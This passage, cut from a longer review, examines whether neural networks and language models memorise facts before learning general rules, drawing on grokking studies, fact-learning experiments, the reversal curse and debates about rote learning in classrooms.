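This is the closest that learning theory comes to proving that a learner needs a store of facts before it can find the pattern. But the learner must already know that the answer is a wiring, and it could write the examples down instead of memorising them. The lamp is also an extreme case, because knowing some of the connected switches doesn't help to predict the lamp when the others are set at random. Brown and colleagues contrast it with their own problems, which a learner can master one part at a time.

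## Whether neural networks memorise before they generalise

Researchers can use a neural network to test directly whether memorising has to come first, because they can pause training at any step and measure the network's accuracy on both training examples and new ones. If accuracy on both rises together, there was no separate stage of memorising.

### Patterns before noise

Early evidence suggested that neural networks learn patterns before they memorise. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Devansh Arpit and colleagues compared networks trained on real images of handwritten digits and everyday objects with networks trained on noise, where random labels replaced the real ones or random dots replaced the images. Noise contains no pattern, so a network can fit it only by memorising. Training progressed differently on the two kinds of data, and the researchers concluded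 from these differences that networks "learn simple patterns first, before memorizing".

A likely reason is that adjustments suiting many examples add up, as they did when Rumelhart's network separated plants from animals before it learned finer distinctions. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the research, describes a mathematical analysis of simple networks that supports this explanation. Random labels split the training signal into many separate parts, and the network learns each part slowly. By this reasoning, a network should learn the rule first whenever its examples show the rule clearly.

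### A network that generalised late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that neural networks can memorise before they generalise. They trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the rest. Some networks fitted the training part while doing no better than chance on the rest, and only much later got the whole table right. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking. Networks trained on a smaller part of the table needed more training before they generalised.

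The most closely studied example is addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112. So 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got these right, but it did badly on the rest until it had been through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent.

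### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network was computing. It places each number on a circle and adds by turning, as someone can find the time five hours after nine o'clock by moving the hour hand. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network combines the angles of the two numbers using identities such as

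cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its highest value, 1, when *c* is correct.

A single frequency is not reliable, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the correct one. When *k* is 14, adding 8 to the answer moves it 112/113 of the way round the circle, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

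Once they knew the final method, they could look for signs of it earlier in training. They found three stages:

- **Memorising (up to pass 1,400).** The network fitted the training sums without using the five frequencies.
- **Forming the circuit (passes 1,400 to 9,400).** A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The network still did badly on new sums, but removing the five frequencies did more and more harm to its answers on the training sums. It was coming to rely on the general method even for sums it had memorised.
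- **Cleaning up (passes 9,400 to 14,000).** The network lost its memorised answers, and its performance on new sums suddenly improved.

The training procedure included weight decay, which slightly shrinks all of a network's internal numbers at every step. Storing thousands of sums separately takes larger numbers than the circular method does, so weight decay gradually removes the stored answers once the circular method works. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), "noise" from the memorised answers hampers the circular method. This explains why the network's scores improved long after that method began to form. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or some similar limit.

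### Whether the general circuit grew out of the memorised answers

There is little sign that the memorised answers helped the circuit form, as the slogan's comparison to scaffolding would require. The network did memorise facts, find the rule and then drop the facts, in that order. But it was not using the five frequencies when it finished memorising, and the stored answers later interfered with the method that used those frequencies. The measurements can't rule out some hidden benefit from memorising, because both mechanisms share the same internal numbers.

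Other experiments also suggest that the two mechanisms compete. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation that Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra example it stores, whereas a general circuit needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the general circuit when there are many examples and the memorising one when there are few. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if they kept training it on a small enough set of examples, and it did. This result, which they called "ungrokking", is hard to explain if memorising is simply a stage on the way to learning the rule.

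*Omnigrok* (2022), by Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, explains the delay differently. A network whose internal numbers are large can fit its training data in many ways that fail on new cases. It quickly finds one of these, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the numbers towards a range where solutions generalise better. Researchers can produce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the numbers a network starts with, which fits this explanation and is also reported in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Omnigrok* also reports grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and data on molecules, but only with an unusual set-up, and the effect was weaker. Long delays may therefore be uncommon outside artificial tasks.

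Even in modular addition, the delay between memorising and generalising depends on how much data the network is trained on. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on enough of the addition table, the errors on training sums and unseen sums fell together.

### A race between memorising and generalising

A network's size matters too. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) tested whether networks memorise first whenever they have room to. The task was division modulo a prime number *p*, where *a*/*b* is the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. With *p* = 7, for example, 3/5 = 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 and 10 − 7 = 3. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of each division table and varied the networks' size by changing the width, how many numbers represent each symbol.

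They first estimated how much a network could memorise by training some on random labels. These networks stored about 0.785 bits for each parameter, or adjustable number. For *p* = 113, the sum is:

- training examples: 113 × 112 / 2 = 6,328
- information in their answers: 6,328 × log₂ 115 ≈ 43,300 bits
- parameters needed to store it: 43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,200

The 115 tokens in the network's vocabulary are the 113 numbers, a division sign and an equals sign. A network of width *d* has 32d² + (2p + 9)d parameters, or 55,138 when *p* is 113 and *d* is 38. If networks memorised first whenever they could, all those wider than about 38 should have memorised first.

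They did not. Song and Ye found three ranges of size:

- The smallest networks learned neither the training half nor the other half in the time available.
- Medium-sized networks generalised at once, meaning that they reached 98 per cent accuracy on the new half no later than they reached 99 per cent on the training half.
- Large networks memorised first and generalised later.

Some networks generalised at once even though they had more than enough parameters to memorise the training answers. For *p* = 107, memorising those answers takes about 48,900 parameters, yet at least one of ten runs with 136,834 parameters, 2.8 times as many, generalised without delay. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that learned both halves of the data had slightly fewer parameters than memorising would take. If the estimate of capacity is right, those networks can't have stored the whole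 training half before finding the rule. But the estimate is based on what networks achieved in training, so it is not a strict upper limit.

Song and Ye explain these results as a race. They measured memorising time as the number of passes a network took to fit a random dataset of the same size, and generalising time as the number it took to reach 99 per cent on the new half of the table. Memorising time depended almost entirely on *f*, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

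memorising time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f) passes

Suppose the data would fill half of a network's capacity. Doubling the number of parameters lowers *f* from 0.5 to 0.25, which cuts memorising time from about 3,100 passes to about 190. According to another fitted formula, the same change makes generalising only 2.2 times faster. So as networks grow, memorising goes from being slower than generalising to being faster.

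Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two times crossed correlated strongly (0.988) with the size at which all ten runs began to memorise first, although the predicted size was typically 48 per cent too large. The delay between memorising and generalising is very short at first. For *p* = 113 and widths from 62 to 66, the quickest of the ten runs generalised only two or three passes after memorising.

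The formulas also predict that, with enough data, networks of every size should generalise first, because making a mostly empty network larger hardly speeds up memorising. Song and Ye calculated that this would happen for primes above about 168. Their experiments showed the predicted trend, but their threshold was too low. In five cases at the primes 173, 181 and 191, all ten runs still memorised first. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried had all ten runs memorise first, although 30 of the 190 runs at 199 still generalised late.

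Some networks that seemed to generalise at once may have memorised the training half slightly earlier, and the scoring could have hidden this. Training randomly switched off a fifth of certain internal values, a technique called dropout. Song and Ye scored the training half with dropout on and the new half with it off, so the networks probably knew the training half better than their scores suggest. With random labels, memorising appeared two to fourteen times faster when the networks were scored without dropout after each pass. This caveat doesn't apply to the networks that were too small to memorise the table.

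### How data and weight decay change the delay

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured several influences on the timing together. He trained simpler networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps, and for these he found that

time to generalise ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64).

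Here *H* is the network's width, *D* the share of the table in the training data, η the size of each training step and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the share of the table makes a network generalise about 4.1 times sooner (2^2.04 ≈ 4.1), while doubling the width makes it generalise only 1.2 times sooner. The formula explains 73 per cent of the variation, and Kataria ran nearly every combination only once.

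The formula gives the total time until a network generalises, so doubling the data need not cut the delay between memorising and generalising by the same factor of 4.1. That delay ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 3 shortened it more than tenfold. Kataria also tracked the overall size of the networks' internal numbers in 14 runs with a clear delay. Between memorising and generalising, it fell to a median of 42 per cent of its earlier value, which fits the idea that weight decay removes memorised answers.

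Kataria's finding that width had a small effect does not contradict the results of Song and Ye. He compared only three widths and measured how soon networks generalised, whereas Song and Ye also asked whether memorising came first.

Data also matters in other tasks. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that had to combine facts. When the training data contained enough examples of such combinations, transformers trained only until they fitted the data did as well as those trained until they grokked. With few examples, the longer training may be necessary.

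A network that has memorised nothing can also improve suddenly late in training. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, June 2026) describes a network with 170 parameters that could only multiply its inputs by weights and add up the results. The data contained a strong pattern and a weaker one, mixed with random noise. Starting from random weights, the network learned both patterns in about ten passes through the data. But when it started out knowing only the strong pattern, it took about 5,500 passes before it suddenly learned the weaker one. Small changes towards the weaker pattern made the network's overall score worse, so it learned that pattern only when random variation between batches of data happened to push it far enough.

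In another test, Ersoy and Wiesner gave the trapped network only 25 training examples. Its error on new cases stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 passes, then dropped sharply. The network was too simple to memorise the noise in those examples, so a network can generalise late without memorising first. The result is weaker evidence about modular arithmetic, because they trapped the network on purpose and its training error fell at the same time as its error on new cases. In ordinary grokking, the network fits its training data long before it generalises.

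### Networks that learn the rule first

A network can also memorise after it has learned the rule, particularly when some of its training examples contradict the rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. One of the wrong examples was 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the true sum is 5485). By step 4,000, the network gave the correct first digit for almost all of the wrong examples, although it had never been shown their true sums. It started to give the wrong answers it had been shown only after step 5,000. By the end of training, it had memorised nearly all of the wrong answers and still added new numbers correctly.

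The network still worked out the true sum for the examples it had memorised, and then seems to have replaced it with the memorised answer. Du and colleagues read off the answer that each layer would have given if it had been the last. For examples with wrong answers, an intermediate layer gave the true first digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. The final layer almost always gave the memorised digit.

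Du and colleagues also found where in the network some of the changes happened. For 3536 + 4028, which the training data gave as 6108 instead of 7564, the activity of the most influential unit fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the network memorised the wrong answer. The unit's response to other sums stayed largely the same. When they put the earlier activity back into the higher layers, the network lost much of its memory for wrong answers but could still add.

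A second task gave similar results. The training text stated facts such as that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and the network had to name the crush of Adam's mentor. For some questions the answer in the training data was wrong, so the network could have memorised a name without identifying Drew. But when Du and colleagues removed the information about the intermediate person, the network also became worse at recalling wrong answers, though the decline was smaller than for correct ones. In both tasks, memorising seems to have depended on the general mechanism, which is the opposite of what the slogan about scaffolding implies.

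Du and colleagues cite grokking as evidence that networks do not always generalise first. Their experimental design makes generalising first more likely, because 95 per cent of the sums followed the rule and only the wrong ones had to be memorised.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (September 2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the same order when the training data contained no wrong examples. They trained small language models on an invented language with sixty words in six classes of ten. Each sentence had one word from each of five classes in a fixed order, and a word from the sixth class at the beginning or the end. The language has 2 million possible sentences, all equally likely.

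The researchers measured, in bits, how unlikely each sentence was according to a model. A model that guesses all six words at random from the whole vocabulary scores 35.44 bits per sentence. One that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised nothing about its training sentences scores log₂(2,000,000) = 20.93 bits. If a model scores lower than that on sentences it was trained on, it must have memorised something about them.

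In all three models, the figures for familiar and new sentences first fell together towards 20.93. The smallest model then stayed close to it. In the larger two, the figure for familiar sentences later dropped below 20.93 while the figure for new ones rose, most of all in the largest model. These two models had learned the grammar first, and memorising then made them worse at using it. They were trained without weight decay to limit memorising, and they went through their million training sentences 128 times.

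Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against John Morris and colleagues' proposal that language models memorise until they run out of capacity and only then generalise. Song and Ye's medium-sized networks are also evidence against that proposal as a general rule, since they generalised while they still had unused capacity. But the pattern in the invented language was unusually easy to find, because each word appeared in about 100,000 training sentences, far more often than most facts appear in ordinary text.

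### Whether memorising first is ever a cause

Networks tend to memorise first when they are large and have few examples of a rule that is hard to find. They tend to learn the rule first, or along with the examples, when it is clear in the data or the network is small enough that memorising takes longer. They usually learn exceptions to a clear rule last.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a paper on how language models generalise from memorised data, cites grokking as a case of generalisation that emerges after extensive memorising. But the memorising need not have caused the generalisation. If a network needed its memorised answers to find the rule, preventing it from memorising should stop or slow generalisation. In modular arithmetic, more data and stronger weight decay each shorten or remove the memorising stage, and networks generalise sooner. These changes could have other effects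 too, but the results count against the idea that networks need that stage.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives the best theoretical argument that memorising is a cause of generalising. It analyses networks in which a hidden layer turns the input into features and an output layer combines these into an answer. Both layers start with random numbers. The hidden layer learns from an error signal that comes back through the output layer, so at first this signal is noise. The output layer then fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features, which amounts to memorising. The signal then begins to carry information about the correct answers, and the hidden layer can learn useful features. Tian therefore writes that the initial memorising "has to happen before feature learning".

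His analysis also explains why weight decay matters. An output layer that fits the data perfectly has no errors left to send back, but weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect. When he trained networks on 40 per cent of the table for addition modulo 71, they generalised with a little weight decay but not without it.

But the hidden layer needs only the signal, and Tian found that starting the output layer's numbers at exactly zero removes the noise and makes the signal useful from the first steps. Networks that started this way learned faster, and deeper ones with little data sometimes took 100 passes instead of 1,000. So the hidden layer can learn only after the output layer starts fitting the answers, but the output layer does not have to memorise them first.

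A network can also skip the delay if it starts with suitable features. Song and Ye cite a demonstration by Adam Pearce and colleagues in which a network started with the numbers arranged on a circle and generalised immediately. A network learning modular addition usually starts without this arrangement, and a list of memorised sums does not provide it.

Some evidence suggests that early memorising can help in other tasks. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* reports that networks sometimes learn a general mechanism faster when the training data repeat examples or mention a few "celebrity" entities very often. The network can then use the mechanism for less common entities too. It may memorise the common items first and build on them. But frequent items also give a more consistent training signal, so repetition might speed up learning even if the network never needed to memorise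 them.

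## How far pretraining a language model resembles rote learning

Some people who want pupils to memorise more find support in the way neural networks learn. Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The Memory Paradox*, compare grokking with the intuition that people develop through long practice. They write that grokking "reveals that repetitive practice may quietly set the stage for profound cognitive breakthroughs". Their argument goes from networks to pupils in four steps:

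1. A network that groks keeps training on examples it already gets right, and only much later starts to get new ones right.
2. Researchers used to dismiss such training as "overfitting", much as educators have criticised "overlearning", which is practice that continues after a pupil has mastered the material.
3. In people, repeated recall gradually turns facts that they have to retrieve consciously into automatic responses, and these support intuition.
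4. Pupils should therefore practise basics such as number facts and vocabulary until they are automatic.

Oakley and colleagues give the example of a child who has practised 4 × 3 = 12 often enough to "feel" that 12 ÷ 3 is 4. They don't want endless drilling without context, and they base most of their case for memorising on research on people. But they also compare human brains with language models, writing that systems like ChatGPT "share striking parallels with how human brains form schemata", because both reduce a great deal of information to simpler patterns.

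The argument from grokking has a gap, because a network that groks can solve problems it has never seen, whereas a child who overlearns 4 × 3 gets faster at a problem she has practised. Dividing 12 by 3 is closer to a new problem, but Oakley and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not an experimental result. The networks that learned modular addition also lost the answers they had memorised, which had interfered with the general method.

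Language models allow a closer comparison with pupils because both learn vocabulary, grammar and facts about the world. The question is whether pretraining involves anything like repetition without understanding.

### Repetition and the amount of text

A pupil who learns by rote repeats the same words many times. Developers of language models have mostly tried to avoid such repetition. According to *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, they have limited training to one or two passes through the text because they worry about memorisation, although the models it cites date from 2023 and 2024. By comparison, the network that grokked addition modulo 113 went through its data about 10,000 times.

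Facts recur far more often than passages do. A model may read that Paris is the capital of France in an encyclopaedia, a novel and a travel guide, in different words each time. This is more like picking up a word from hundreds of conversations than chanting a times table. But a fact about an obscure village may appear only once.

Language models also read far more than any pupil could. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked models over up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. Someone who heard three words a second for sixteen hours a day, from birth to age twenty, would hear about 1.3 billion words. A trillion tokens is several hundred times as much.

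This difference makes it risky to argue that pupils can do without drill because language models can. A model's training text is so large that it repeats common facts in many wordings. A pupil with three history lessons a week doesn't get that repetition, and may need deliberate practice to remember the same facts.

### Predicting words from their context

During pretraining, a model predicts each word from the words before it. In a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France, both phrases make "Paris" more likely, so the model can link the city with both, which a rote learner would not do.

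But predicting words does not guarantee useful links. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowing that Paris is France's capital from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". A learner can apply the knowledge in many contexts, but the remembered sentence may help only when the same words come up again. If the fact appeared in the training text only in that sentence, a model could predict the last word equally well whether it had learned the fact or just the wording. Whether pretraining resembles rote learning therefore depends partly on how varied the text is.

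### What a model learns first

Liu and colleagues measured when ten models, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, learned to do 91 simple tasks. They tested each model at about twenty points in its training and noted when it first got 80 per cent of a task's questions right. The models learned copying first and changing letters to capitals soon afterwards, followed by word forms, such as turning "run" into "running", and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning last.

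The order was similar even in models trained on different text. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

Some tasks combined simpler ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both the *-ing* form and capital letters. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it learned the combined task before one of the parts, and in three before both.

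These results partly support each side of the classroom dispute. The models learned word forms, which mostly follow rules, before much of their factual knowledge. This counts somewhat against the claim that facts must come first, though the models could have memorised the forms of common verbs. They did learn facts before complex reasoning, as that claim predicts. But they may not have needed the facts to reason, since harder tasks may simply take longer to learn.

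Zucchet and colleagues looked more closely at how a model learns facts. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, which gave each person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and home city. The wording varied, and the researchers tested the models on sentences they had not used for that person in training, so reciting a remembered sentence would not help. Learning had three phases:

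- **General statistics.** The model quickly learned which employers, cities and so on were common, but not which person they belonged to.
- **A plateau.** Its performance then stopped improving. This phase lasted longer when there were more people to learn about, almost in proportion to their number.
- **Individual facts.** Only then did the model begin to learn who was born where and who worked for whom.

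During the plateau, the model was developing a way to look facts up. To predict where someone works, it has to use the person's name. At first, attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier word influences a prediction, gave most weight to phrases such as "works for", which are enough for guessing a common employer. While the name has little influence on the answer, a wrong answer does little to correct what the model stores about that name.

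To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from early in the first model's training, when that model was drawing on the wrong words, than with patterns from before training began.

So the model developed its means of looking facts up while it still knew almost no individual facts, which is close to the reverse of memorising first and understanding later. Repetition did help this means to form, because the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The researchers made the frequency of the *k*-th most common person proportional to 1/*k*^α, and an α between 0.6 and 0.8 shortened the plateau most. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth. But the model then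 learned more slowly about rarely mentioned people. Starting with a small group and adding everyone else later worked better than any fixed set of frequencies.

For one kind of task, this is good evidence that practising a few facts thoroughly can make others easier to learn. Zucchet and colleagues compare it to infants seeing the same few faces again and again. But the few people in the model's training data kept appearing in new sentences, which is quite unlike chanting. Training too heavily on these people lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted.

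Adding facts after the initial training was harder. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, it quickly lost much of what it had learned about the old ones. Mixing the old biographies back in only partly solved the problem.

### Facts learned with a meaningless symbol

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Qinyuan Wu and colleagues trained language models in a way much closer to rote learning. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, including a book's author, a country's capital and a person's mother. They wrote each fact as two names, such as Gene Finley and Cody Ross, with a symbol between them instead of a sentence. Each relation had its own symbol, which was new to the model. They trained their main model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was already pretrained, on these strings twenty times.

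Next, Wu and colleagues gave the symbol a meaning. They took 50 of the 100 facts in each relation and trained the model for one pass on ordinary questions and answers, all in one wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Then they tested it with ten new wordings. The share of answers containing the right name rose from 36 per cent before this second stage to 76 per cent afterwards, even for facts left out of it.

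All eight models tested became substantially more accurate. The method also worked with questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, as long as the names stayed in English. In a further test on authors, the model could answer 76 per cent of newly worded questions after a second stage with only one fact and one question, repeated eight times.

Longer memorising led to better use of the facts later. The table shows the results for authors, with 50 facts in the second stage.

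| Passes in the rote stage | Facts recalled with the symbol | Newly worded questions answered after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Much of this improvement came from having more facts to use, since the model had memorised only about half of them after three passes. But after six passes it could recall all of them, and four more passes still raised its later score from 89 to 98 per cent. This looks like a benefit from overlearning, and it supports Oakley and colleagues better than grokking does.

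However, the scores may overstate what the model learned. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next fifty tokens, and most names had only one partner to recall. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random starting points, the model produced the right partner about a quarter of the time even when the prompt was small talk, such as a comment about the weather.

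A stricter measure is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. This rose from about 0 to 0.17 in the second stage for newly worded questions, but it did not change for small talk. The model had therefore connected the symbol with the relation, but less securely than the figure of 76 per cent suggests.

The experiment also can't show that rote learning is necessary for understanding, because the model already had the concepts. Pretraining had taught it how people use the words "mother", "author" and "capital" in several languages, so it only had to learn which of these relations each new symbol stood for. Similarly, a pupil might memorise "Kalindor, Nowy Targ" and many similar pairs before her teacher explains that each is a country and its capital. She could then use the pairs at once, but they would not have taught her what a capital is.

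Memorising the pairs did little to fix their meaning, and they could even take on a second one. After a model had memorised pairs of mothers and children, Wu and colleagues took half of the pairs and trained it on statements that one member of each pair was abusing the other. The model then produced the same kind of statement about the other half.

The facts could also be taught without the rote stage. Ordinary fine-tuning with ten wordings of each question reached about 90 per cent accuracy, the same as the two-stage method with ten wordings, but it needed twice as much training text.

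Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that memorising "strengthens the factual scaffolding needed for more complex inference". They base this partly on a test in which the model learned that A was the mother of B and that B had studied at C, and was then asked where A's child had studied. A model that first spent twenty passes memorising who was whose mother got 36 per cent right, compared with 14 per cent for one that did not. Five, ten or fifteen passes made no difference to this score but slightly improved results on a multiple-choice version. Models with a longer rote stage also had more total training on these facts, so the test does not show that rote learning caused the improvement.

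### Facts that a model can recite but not use

An earlier experiment found that a language model could memorise facts and still fail to answer most questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one six-sentence biography, which gave their date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in that order. After 540 passes through the biographies, a model could reproduce them almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. It got only 9.7 per cent right, and neither larger models nor more passes solved the problem.

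Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Even shuffling the same six sentences into five orders raised it to 70 per cent. Including varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about people who had only one biography.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had seen one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent. The model had learned something like "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta", instead of linking the employer with the person. That is enough to recite a biography but not to answer a question that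 gives only the person's name. When the model had seen five varied biographies per person, the classifiers identified all six facts almost perfectly soon after the name.

Dates of birth fit this explanation. They always came straight after the name, and the model trained on single biographies answered 33 per cent of questions about them correctly, far more than for the other facts.

In another version of the experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people with the biographies from the start. The model then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, although each person still had only one biography. It learned the facts in the questions first and then connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to pupils studying from past exam papers. Storing all the facts first and learning to use them later worked much worse in this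 experiment.

The main finding has held up. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with data on 20 million people and a billion-parameter model, and Zucchet and colleagues also treat varied wording as crucial for learning facts. The finding matters less for famous facts, which real training text already states in many ways, than for facts that appear only once or twice.

### Facts learned in one direction

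Varied wording does not help if every version gives the parts of a fact in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact came in thirty wordings, all with the name first. The model produced the right description half the time when prompted with the name, but when prompted with the description it never produced the right name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random name.

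There was a similar imbalance with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact stated in the question, so the problem lay in retrieving what they had learned in training.

Berglund and colleagues contrast this with people, who can answer "Who was the first woman in space?" after learning that Valentina Tereshkova was. But people have similar difficulties with some material. Someone who can recite the alphabet may need to start from an earlier letter to work out what comes before Q. In Pan and Rickard's review of retrieval practice, people who had practised recalling one part of a fact were often little better at recalling another part. In this respect, language models resemble pupils who have learned something by rote.

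Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", persisted even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attributed this to the large number of rare facts, which are less likely than common ones to appear in both orders. They reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text that kept names intact.

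Ordinary training still has this weakness. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested models on four sets of reversed questions, and the models trained only to predict the next word scored close to zero. One set had 1,000 invented items and 20 relations, each with a reverse. The model learned nearly 20,000 facts in both directions and another 200 in one direction only. It could not reverse those 200, so it had stored many facts without applying a simple pattern that runs through them.

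Models were better at answering questions that reversed a fact they had learned when the training hid words from each statement and required the model to fill them in. On facts about invented celebrities, a model that reads text in both directions reached 86.4 per cent accuracy with this training, and an ordinary language model reached 45.0 per cent. But accuracy fell to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. The models also seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate items, since their internal activity for the two was very different.

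Coda-Forno and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion parameters. The leading systems of late 2026 may answer many reversed questions correctly because they have read the facts in both directions, so users may rarely notice the problem.

### What makes a stored fact usable

The text just before each fact probably explains why rote learning worked for Wu and colleagues but failed for Allen-Zhu and Li. In Wu and colleagues' strings, only a name and a symbol came before the answer, so the model had to link the answer with them. In the biographies, the employer followed four other facts about the person, which the model could use to predict the employer. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the person's full name in every sentence, their classifiers could identify the employer before it appeared more than half the time, up from about 2 per cent.

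When Wu and colleagues left out the symbol and trained a model on bare pairs of names, the second stage did not help the model with newly worded questions. The symbol had no meaning at first, but it marked which pairs had the same relation. Even this rote learning gave the model some structure that a plain list of pairs would not have.

Prior knowledge probably contributed too. Wu and colleagues' models had been through ordinary pretraining, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's had been trained only on biographies. Wu and colleagues' models also had only 500 facts to learn, compared with 600,000 for Allen-Zhu and Li's. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear how much each one mattered.

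The reversal curse has a similar explanation. A model that has only learned to go from a name to a description has had no practice going the other way. Wu and colleagues gave a model that practice for some of the mother-child pairs in their study, and its accuracy on reversed questions about the remaining pairs rose from 0 to 26 per cent.

In all these experiments, the model could use a repeated fact only if training had also linked it to the cue a later question would give. Teachers see something similar in pupils who have learned the eight times table only as a chant. When asked for seven eights, they have to work up from "one eight is eight".

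## Whether a language model can reason without its stored facts

Researchers can test the removal claim more directly on language models than on people, because they can cut memorised material out of a trained model, or train one that never has to store most of its facts, and then check how well it reasons.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), that pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives a model knowledge, and it builds the internal procedures the model uses to solve problems. He wants to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core", and have the model look up facts when it needs them. An earlier post of his, quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, describes a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally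 sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". In the interview he guessed that one billion parameters might eventually be enough.

Karpathy's reason is that memory may get in the way of generalising. A language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice. People can't, so they have to look for patterns. He thinks that models are "distracted" by what they remember, and that this is partly why AI agents struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet. But he would leave a model some basic knowledge, because a model that looked everything up could not reason internally.

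The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees that a model with less knowledge would be cheaper to run, but doubts that knowledge gets in the way. He thinks an equally clever version of himself who knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". Sean Goedecke likes the idea of a small model that could run all day on a phone, but is also suspicious of it, because reasoning may need a lot of background knowledge. Karpathy's view implies that facts are mainly a means of learning procedures, while his critics' view implies that some reasoning depends on facts the model still holds.

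### Cutting out memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorised text from OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They assumed that a model uses some of its machinery for almost all text and some for only a few passages, and separated the two as follows:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each grid of parameters they studied, they recorded the activity going in and the error signals coming back.
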